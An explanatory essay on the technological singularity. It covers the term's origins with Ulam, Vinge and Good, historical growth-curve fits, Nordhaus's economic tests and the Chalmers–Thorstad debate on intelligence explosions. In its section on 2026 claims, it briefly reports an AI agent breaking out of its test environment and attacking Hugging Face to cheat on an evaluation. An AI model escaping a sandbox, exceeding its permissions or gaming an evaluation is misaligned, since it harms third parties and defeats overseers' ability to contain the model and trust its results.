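# The technological singularity as a threshold in human affairs, and whether more powerful technology brings greater risk

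## What do people mean by the singularity, and by a threshold in human affairs?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that earlier ways of living and predicting no longer apply. The idea reached print in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) memorial article for his fellow mathematician, who helped to found game theory and modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating changes in technology and in how people live. In Ulam's paraphrase, these changes seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in history beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

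Ulam gave the singularity one sentence, with no date, no argument and no mention of intelligent machines, although von Neumann had spent his last years on a theory of automata. His choice of words may have been more exact than it looks. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point where a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value in any neighbourhood of the point, however small. On the next page Ulam wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", which is the technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. The technique cannot extend a function to an essential singularity, because the function has no value there. Ulam did not connect the two remarks, but together they suggest a point at which knowledge of history no longer helps with forecasting.

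Thirty-five years later, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He cautioned that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. People who say von Neumann foresaw superintelligent AI are therefore reading Vinge's idea into Ulam's sentence.

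### Three meanings of one word

Writers since then have used "singularity" to mean at least three different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, distinguished them in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) as accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion.

Accelerating change is the meaning closest to von Neumann's. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. His *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) argued that each stage of technology provides better tools for making the next, that success attracts more resources, and that when one method reaches its limits another replaces it. His main evidence was a plot of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

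From this and a broader reading of history, Kurzweil concluded that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. If the first decade runs at twice the starting rate, it yields 20 years' worth of progress. The next yields 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460 over the century. The main weakness in this argument is that the overall rate of progress has no agreed unit, unlike computing speed per dollar, which engineers can measure.

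It is also hard to say where on such a curve the threshold lies. An exponential curve grows by the same factor every decade and has no special point. Even Kurzweil's steeper version, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, stays finite at every date. (Hyperbolic growth would have a special point, because it reaches infinity at a finite date.) Kurzweil conceded that mathematically there is no discontinuity or rupture, but he still called the singularity a rupture in human history because he thought the change would look like one to people with unaided brains. On his account, humanity crosses the threshold when progress becomes too fast for unenhanced humans to follow, so where the threshold lies depends on their abilities as well as on the technology.

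In the event-horizon sense, humanity crosses the threshold when something smarter than humans begins to drive events, because people can no longer predict what will follow. Vinge reasoned from an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions on living animals, one generation at a time, whereas humans can work through "what if" questions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought an intelligence that ran those simulations at much higher speed would leave humans as far behind as humans have left the other animals. He placed the singularity at the point where "our models must be discarded", and he first noticed the effect among his fellow science-fiction writers, who found that they could not see past a certain point when they tried to extrapolate honestly.

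The strength of this claim depends on how much is supposed to be unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong form with chess, arguing that to know where the computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. This is true of single moves, but a spectator who cannot guess any of them can still predict, with some confidence, that Deep Blue will beat a weak opponent. Kurzweil rejected the strong form, and held that people today can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

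The term "intelligence explosion" refers to a cause of the singularity. The British statistician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how such an explosion might happen. He guessed that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much but pose no new problem of principle, and a baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected science to then develop explosively, meaning far faster than any science ever had.

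The most widely quoted version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In this version, humanity crosses the threshold when machines can improve their successors without human help. The main dispute about the argument is whether each improvement would make the next one easier or harder.

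The intelligence explosion is the meaning of "singularity" that has spread furthest among philosophers. David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* that the explosion itself is now often called the singularity.

In their modest forms, the three ideas fit together fairly well: technology accelerates, this produces minds better than ours, and such minds are hard to predict. But Yudkowsky pointed out that their strong forms contradict one another. Someone who extends a smooth curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, is predicting a period that Vinge thought we couldn't foresee. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after machines take over the work, contrary to Good's argument.

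The founders of the idea also mixed the meanings. Vinge treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity in one passage and an "intellectual runaway" as its essence in another. Yudkowsky took the event horizon to be the original meaning and credited Vinge with coining the word. But Vinge's own bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first printed piece on the subject, an opinion column in *Omni* magazine, to January 1983, a quarter of a century after Ulam's article.

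### Claims that it has already begun

The mixture of meanings matters more now that prominent people say the singularity has arrived. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. He also wrote that in the most important ways the 2030s might not be wildly different, and he predicted systems that find novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots doing tasks in the real world in 2027. Such a timetable would be impossible past Vinge's horizon, so Altman was using Vinge's image for something much closer to Kurzweil's smooth curve.

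In July 2026 Altman went further, saying "we are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk said much the same that month in response to a post about recent advances. These included an incident in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, was unconvinced, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). The models had been pursuing a task that people set them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. For Jackson, a singularity would require an AI that chose its own goals and could sustain itself. None of the three older meanings requires this independence. For example, an AI could set off Good's explosion while doing what its owners asked.

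Academics quoted in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answered Altman using a sense of the term closer to Good's, saying that AI cannot yet make itself smarter. According to TechSpot (2026), the payments company Stripe told its investors that the singularity had begun on January 1, 2026, but acknowledged that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked".

Much of this disagreement disappears once "singularity" is defined. If it means accelerating change, Altman and Stripe have a reasonable but weak case, since any date on an exponential curve can be called the beginning. If it means a completed intelligence explosion, their claim is premature. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described the situation in August, when frontier models had begun to automate research and make original discoveries, but humans still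 chose the research goals, validated the results and ran the computing infrastructure. The loop that Good described had started to form but was not yet complete.

### Vinge's forecast, thirty-three years on

Like Good before him, Vinge gave dates. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, but the science writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making that same promise for thirty years. Vinge therefore specified that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

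The thirty years ended in March 2023 without a machine that surpassed people in all areas. The wider window has four years left, and the forecast looks far more plausible now than it did for most of the time since Vinge made it. In 2007 he gave a talk entitled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?". His 1993 paper had already described how the forecast might fail. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to keep it rising, and nothing would ever "wake up". The clock speeds of single processors did stall in the middle of that decade, but total computing power kept growing as manufacturers used more processors in parallel. By the summer of 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI was saying that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

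Opinion on the remaining four years is split. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) puts superhuman AI twenty years away, "like fusion power". His post rests on his 2005 review of Kurzweil, which may still be sound about economics but is a poor guide to what systems built two decades later can do.

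Vinge's forecast is also hard to score because he allowed several routes to superhuman intelligence, including an interface between person and computer so close that the user could reasonably count as superhuman. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test of 1993. By that loose standard, the forecast had nearly come true when he made it, but it remains open if superhuman intelligence means a machine that outdoes people at everything. His prediction that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived remains untested.

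In 1962 Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century. Neither forecast came true. His argument does not depend on these dates, but his record is a reason to be more suspicious of the timing of such forecasts than of their logic.

### Whether it comes, and whether it is dangerous

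Vinge expected the singularity and feared it, and human extinction was among the outcomes he considered. Many people since have held both beliefs, but they are separate claims. The threshold claim is that at some point technological change becomes so fast or deep that earlier ways of living and predicting no longer apply, dividing human history into a before and an after. The power-risk claim is that the chance of catastrophe rises as technology becomes more powerful.

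Good accepted a threshold but drew the opposite conclusion about danger. His 1965 paper opens by stating that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". As jefftk reads him, he seems to have thought that people would kill themselves off without such a machine. If he was right, the most powerful technology ever built would make catastrophe less likely. Vinge objected that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The objection is about whether the machine would be safe, not whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

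Conversely, danger can grow without a singularity. Suppose technology improves by a steady 2% a year and no machine ever designs its successor. People in each generation would recognise their grandparents' world, and no date would divide history into a before and an after. But the equipment for making a deadly virus would slowly get cheaper, so every year a few more people would be able to start a pandemic. Von Neumann's own fears did not depend on a singularity either. Ulam recalled that after the Second World War von Neumann wrongly considered another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate. In 1955 von Neumann devoted an essay to whether humanity could survive its technology.

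An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which it could never recover. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. The hazard rate is the chance of an existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that humanity has survived so far.

Small hazard rates compound. Suppose the rate is 1% a century. The chance of surviving one century is 0.99, the chance of surviving two is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and the chance of surviving a hundred is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times:

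0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

A yearly risk that most people would ignore in their own lifetimes thus leaves humanity with about a 37% chance of surviving another 10,000 years, roughly the time since farming began. If the risk were a tenth as large, the chance would be about 90%. With any constant risk above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero as the period grows longer.

The power-risk claim implies that the risk rises as technology advances. At a constant 1% a century, humanity would have a 93% chance of surviving seven centuries. If the risk started at 1% and doubled every century, the chance would be about 18%. The doubling rate is arbitrary and only illustrates the effect.

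## Does history show change accelerating towards a threshold?

Many people who expect a singularity argue from history. Population, wealth and technology have grown faster and faster over thousands of years, and on this view the trend leads to the threshold. The argument works only if this growth has been hyperbolic, not merely exponential.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

A single equation covers the main kinds of growth. Let A be the thing that grows, such as the number of people alive or the size of the economy, and let dA/dt be the speed at which it grows:

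dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly growth depends on the level already reached. If r = 0, A rises by the same amount every year, which is linear growth. If r = 1, A rises by the same percentage every year and doubles at regular intervals, which is exponential growth. If r is greater than 1, the percentage rises as A rises, which is hyperbolic growth. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

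Suppose r = 2, k = 0.02 a year and A starts at 1. A grows at 2% a year at first and takes 25 years to double. By then it is growing at 4% a year, so the next doubling takes 12.5 years and the one after that 6.25. The doubling times always add up to less than 50 years, however many there are, so A passes every finite value before year 50. An exponential curve with the same starting rate reaches only 2.7 by then. The difference is hard to see early on, since after ten years the hyperbolic curve is at 1.25 and the exponential one is at 1.22.

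Nothing physical can become infinite, but Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a hyperbolic curve can still describe a process well for a long time, as long as people remember that something outside the model will take over before the curve reaches infinity. The threshold claim requires only that growth has followed such a curve for a long time and still does, not that it ever becomes infinite.

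### Curves fitted to the past

More than a century ago, the American historian Henry Adams tried to predict when accelerating progress would reach its limit. According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction and later extended it to human thought. He concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. But coal output that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially and never becomes infinite, so the coal figures alone could not have given him a date.

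Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois had a better method. In 1960 they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a hyperbola to them. In the equation above, this gives an exponent of almost exactly 2. Their curve reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years, and they named their paper after the most likely day, Friday 13 November. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, a later work by modellers of world history, calls the fit extremely accurate.

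They also had a reason to expect this shape. Most animals compete for food as their numbers rise, so crowding slows their growth. But people can talk to each other and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural hazards and improving its living conditions. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster did not believe that the human population would become infinite. He wanted to draw attention to population growth, and the paper proposed that societies keep their numbers constant by having smaller families.

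The predicted doomsday, 13 November 2026, passed last month with a little over eight billion people alive. The forecast had held up for a surprisingly long time. In 1994, halfway between the paper and its doomsday, population was ahead of the forecast, as the mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. *End of the world in 2026?* estimates that population began to fall behind the forecast around 2000. The formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, more than three times the real number.

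In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer extended the record back a million years and gave the pattern a clearer economic explanation. In Ord's summary, Kremer found that the growth rate at any time was roughly proportional to the size of the population, which again means an exponent of about 2. He reasoned that more people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea once someone has had it. Better technology then lets the land feed more people, who have more ideas in turn. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. When Europeans reached them, the larger regions, which had started with room for more people, had more advanced technology. This comparison supports the mechanism without relying on the shape of a curve. Kremer was explaining the past and did not set a date for a singularity.

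Robin Hanson, another economist, instead fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three phases of exponential growth in a 2000 paper. He called them hunting, farming and industry. Output grew about a hundred times faster in each phase than in the one before, and rose by a factor of a few hundred before the next phase began. If the pattern continued, a new phase might begin within a century, with an economy that doubled in days, though Hanson thought the data suggested this only weakly.

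In the most elaborate attempt, David Roodman (2020) fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, going back to 10,000 BC. The model includes random shocks to account for events such as wars, plagues and lucky decades, so it produces a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. In half of them, output reaches infinity by 2047.

### How much the curves can bear

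These studies rest on weak data. Nobody counted the world's population in the year 1 or a million years earlier, so scholars estimate it from archaeological remains, scattered records and assumptions about how many people the land could feed. To estimate output, they usually multiply the population estimate by an assumed income per head, which barely changes until recent centuries. The long series for output therefore mostly repeats the population series, and a hyperbola that fits both is not much better supported than one that fits population alone.

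The dates are also much less certain than the fits suggest. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with a slightly different exponent and a doomsday around 2100, more than 70 years after the original date, also matches the population record reasonably well. Von Foerster's margin of error was five and a half years, but it covered only the scatter of the data around the best curve, on the assumption that this curve was the right one.

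If, as Hanson found, three separate exponentials describe the past about as well as one smooth hyperbola, the data cannot settle which is right. A hyperbolic trend implies a date for the threshold. If history instead moves in jumps, the steady growth between them does not indicate when the next one will come, and the only guide is the timing of two earlier transitions, to farming and to industry.

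The most serious objection is that the acceleration stopped. World population was growing by about 2% a year in the 1960s and now grows by less than 1%. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that this slowdown cancelled the singularity. More people had produced more technology, which had in turn led to more people, but this loop broke when technology no longer increased the population. Machinery made up for some of the loss after the Industrial Revolution, but societies were no longer adding potential researchers at an ever faster rate. Alexander adds that AI could restore the loop by turning money into researchers. If he is right, the long record shows that the loop can produce accelerating growth, but we cannot tell from population figures whether AI can restart it.

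Slow growth may also tend to persist. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* points out that periods of fast acceleration tend to follow one another, as do periods of stagnation. Roodman left this pattern out to keep his model simple. The commenter estimates that correcting for it would delay Roodman's date by at least 20 to 40 years.

Charts of milestones are weaker evidence than any of these curves, because someone has to choose the milestones. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil, who holds that technological progress feeds on itself, has placed the first life, brains capable of abstract thought and human technology on one rising curve that leads to a singularity in the mid-2040s. If a person picks events from a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, each gap is a tenth of the one before it, and history appears to accelerate towards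 the present. A person who chose events in the same way in 1800 would have found it accelerating towards 1800. People easily make this mistake because they know recent history in much finer detail. They list the web and the smartphone as two events but treat farming, which took thousands of years to develop and spread, as one. Estimates of population and output are rough, but they at least measure the same thing in every period.

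### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, asked how an approaching singularity would affect ordinary economic statistics. He circulated a paper on this in 2015, revised it in 2017 and published it in 2021 as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*

He starts from the premise that rapid progress in computing need not speed up the whole economy. People may love their iPhones, he writes, but "they cannot eat the electronic output". The effect on the economy depends on how easily information can replace the other inputs to production, such as labour, energy and materials. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and the elasticity is above 1, firms increase their use of computing relative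 to labour by more than 1%, so computing takes a larger share of their spending. If the elasticity is below 1, that share shrinks.

In Nordhaus's (2017) model, the economy has two inputs: labour, which grows slowly or not at all, and information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, scarce labour limits growth, and better computers eventually stop mattering. If it is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate. If it is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production, including the production of more information capital. Because each unit also keeps getting better, the growth rate rises without limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also puts the dividing line at 1, and notes that above it an economy can keep growing just by accumulating capital, even if technology stands still.

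Nordhaus ran a simulation with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improved by 10% a year. Little seemed to happen for decades, but after about 70 years growth soared. Wages soared too, even though nearly all income went to the owners of capital, because total income grew faster than workers' share of it shrank. Output in this model stays finite at every date, unlike in hyperbolic growth, so Nordhaus chose a practical threshold of 20% annual economic growth, at which an economy doubles in less than four years. In the simulation, growth passed 20% at about the time capital's share of income passed 80%.

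He then looked for the signs of this process in American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | It is close to 1, and the estimates cannot show on which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
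| Capital's share of income is rising | It has gained almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| The capital stock is rising ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | The share is rising, especially for intellectual property | Positive |
| Productivity is speeding up outside the computing industries, where gains that official statistics miss in computing should appear | There was no broad rise up to 2014 | Negative |

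The sixth test was a reply to Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who thought official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus agreed that the statistics understated some gains, such as those from mobile phones. But if firms elsewhere were getting much better computing than the statistics recorded, their own productivity should have risen without an apparent cause, and it had not.

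He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the products of fast-improving industries, which could raise growth without making it unlimited. Across 89 categories of spending between 1929 and 2012, the goods whose prices fell fastest instead took a slightly smaller share of budgets, which slowed growth by around 0.1% a year.

Only two of the six signs were present, and both were developing slowly. On a straight-line projection, capital's share of income would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would need more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near". The published article's opening, reproduced in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls this conclusion tentative and presents the tests as a means of early warning.

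In his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson thought the paper set a good standard, but cautioned that this was far from the only possible economic model of a singularity. The straight-line projections can also put the date too late, because they extend decades of ordinary growth, and under the theory growth rises sharply after those decades.

Past data may also be a poor guide to the elasticity, which matters most, for a reason Nordhaus himself gave. When an airline goes from two pilots to one, output per pilot doubles, but when a drone needs no pilot, output per pilot becomes infinite. Nearly all the machines in his data still needed an operator, so the data could not show what happens when machines need none.

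This largely explains why other forecasts are so much earlier than his. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* cites the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate of about a 50% chance by 2050 of AI that makes the world economy grow by 20–30% a year. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets Nordhaus's result beside a newer model in which growth could exceed 30% a year in 2045. It observes that a broad range of economic models predict explosive growth if AI lets capital replace labour. The forecasters disagree mainly about whether and when AI will do that.

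### The same signs in 2025 and 2026

Nordhaus's data ended years before ChatGPT, so his result describes an economy that had hardly begun to use modern AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of his tests every month, among 12 American indicators. In July 2026 it rated two indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. A few weeks earlier, the lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) had counted two strong, three mild and seven neutral. The indicator that moved from neutral to mild was real interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer soon.

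The three tests have given much the same results as they did for Nordhaus. Productivity growth shows no break from recent levels, and total output is growing at around its historical average. Capital's share of income is still rising, which the lab rates as strong evidence. Information capital's share is rising too. The share of software and research in the capital stock also counts as strong evidence, but computing equipment's share of all equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and has only returned to its level of the early 2000s.

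To rate an indicator, the lab fits a trend to data from before 2020 and simulates what would have happened if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. It counts a reading at or above the 95th percentile of those simulations as "strong" evidence, its top rating. A rise that began long before modern AI and simply continued can therefore earn that rating, and the lab describes the rise in capital's share of income as one of this kind. Nordhaus had already warned that economists did not understand why the share was rising, and that housing and measurement errors might account for much of the increase.

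The lab has also dropped one of the tests that Nordhaus counted against a singularity. He expected a singularity to make capital grow faster than output, but in his data capital fell relative to output. The lab's economists think the same fall would happen in an economy running on self-improving machines, because each unit of capital would eventually produce more and more.

Some economists do see a change in productivity. According to Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of Capital Economics argued that AI was already making a large contribution, because output in America's information and communication industries had risen in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. But these industries are a small part of the economy and among the heaviest users of AI. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that workers used generative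 AI in only 5.7% of their hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. If AI made people 20% more productive in those hours, total output would rise by only about 1%. Brown could therefore be right about these industries even though the national figures barely change.

Recent payroll records provide tentative evidence about substitution, the quantity Nordhaus found hardest to estimate. In a sample of 25,000 American firms, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8% a year since ChatGPT appeared in the occupations most exposed to AI, but grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The losses tend to fall in jobs where people hand whole tasks to AI, with no clear pattern in jobs where they work alongside it. This is consistent with AI starting to replace some labour. However, these young workers made up only 7.4% of the sample, the gap is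 modest across workers of all ages, and some researchers attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

Investment has changed far more than any of these measures. The five largest operators of data centres spent about $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, which cites estimates of $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. The 2027 figure would be about 19% of all private fixed investment in the United States. This spending reflects what the companies expect, and they may be wrong. The economic model behind the estimates starts with the spending and calculates the boom needed to justify it, with average growth rising from 2% to 7% a year. Growth of 7% would be extraordinary for a rich country, but only about a third of the rate Nordhaus chose to mark a singularity.

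## Could machines that improve machines produce the threshold?

AI could restart the old loop between population and technology if machines did the research. The loop would be tightest if machines researched AI itself, because each advance would improve the researchers. I. J. Good described this process in 1965, and Chalmers turned Good's description into a formal argument in 2010.

### The argument in steps

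Chalmers set the argument out in steps so that anyone who rejects the conclusion would have to name the step they reject. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. Before long, there will be machines at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there are, there will soon be machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there are, there will soon be superintelligent machines, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
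4. So, before too long, there will be superintelligent machines.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. Chalmers adds to every step the condition that nothing stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. Nuclear war, an energy shortage or a decision not to continue could stop them. He thought such a decision was the most likely way for the argument to fail.

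For step 1, he argues that the brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do so faster. For step 2, he argues that people can usually improve the methods they use to build software. Some other ways of producing intelligence cannot be improved to produce more of it. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot refine the method to get geniuses, and a more accurate simulation of a brain is still only as clever as that brain. But a program that learns will usually do better with a better learning algorithm.

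The argument depends mainly on step 3. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than they are. By Good's reasoning, it can design a machine they could not. But repeating this leads to superintelligence only if the gains do not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. Chalmers therefore relies on a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the process. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

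Chalmers calls this thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument, but his defence of it is short. He says that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have produced nothing important. He adds that the thesis only needs to hold for one class of machines, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. The argument also does not need a single quantity called intelligence. If better programmers can build still better programmers, programming ability could explode by itself, and any ability that rises with it, perhaps scientific reasoning, would explode too.

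In his later reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers wrote that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regretted that no commentator had concentrated on it. He also repeated a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher trains even better teachers, who train better ones still, leading to a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, probably because pupils' brains limit what better teaching can achieve. A defender of Good's argument can answer that an AI designer can improve the pupil's brain as well as the lessons, but the parody still shows that people can use a skill to improve that same skill without causing an explosion.

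### Thorstad's doubts, and the replies

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is the most detailed philosophical criticism. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. He gives five reasons to doubt that growth and argues that neither Chalmers nor the philosopher Nick Bostrom has overcome them.

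He first argues that it would be extraordinary for exponential or hyperbolic growth to last until machines exceed people as people exceed mice, so anyone who predicts it needs extraordinary evidence. A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about the paper, replies that the world economy has grown roughly hyperbolically for thousands of years, so it would not be extraordinary for that pattern to continue. But growth stopped accelerating in the second half of the twentieth century. An explosion would now be a return to the old pattern, and predicting a return requires more evidence than predicting a continuation.

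Good ideas also become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars that companies spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put in far more labour and money as research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same decline, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

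The best reply, from the same reader, accepts all of this but points out that progress can accelerate even if each doubling of ability is harder than the last, as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Human research effort depends on how many people an industry can hire, but when machines do the research, each advance adds to the effort available for the next. Whether that is enough depends on how much effort each advance adds and how much harder the next one is.

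Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a process, the whole process gets at most ten times faster, however much they improve that part. AI research depends on mines, chip factories and power stations as well as software, and it isn't plausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong objection to unlimited growth, but it does little to rule out very fast change. As Ord notes, if AI research ran only ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, which could be dangerous enough.

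Thorstad adds that every route to better AI will eventually meet physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing in more of them makes chips overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that limits exist, but he would be surprised if evolution had happened to stop near them with the human brain. Speed alone might also be enough to surpass us. In his reply, he imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project did in five years. It would be far beyond us even if none of its individual thoughts were better than ours. An explosion would end at the limits, and nobody has yet shown whether they are slightly or far above human ability.

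Thorstad's last reason for doubt is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

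However, this depends on the scale. Ord points out that Elo ratings, the usual measure of skill at chess, are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating grows linearly while its odds of winning grow exponentially. The problem affects both sides, since Chalmers admits that the proportionality thesis may also be true on one scale and false on another. Thorstad is right to ask defenders of the singularity which kind of intelligence they expect to explode, and why having more of it would bring great power.

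Thorstad makes two objections to Chalmers's Turing example. First, it is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had yet to be made, whereas the proportionality thesis has to hold over many generations of machines. Second, intelligence is not the same as the ability to design things, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers could speak only of design ability instead, but Thorstad answers that Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was not small. Thorstad has the better argument here, and the example gives the thesis almost no support, although this does not make the thesis false.

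Bostrom's argument, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), starts from a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If a machine supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this by supposing that machines doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort put into them stayed roughly constant, which he considers roughly in line with Moore's law and software improvements.

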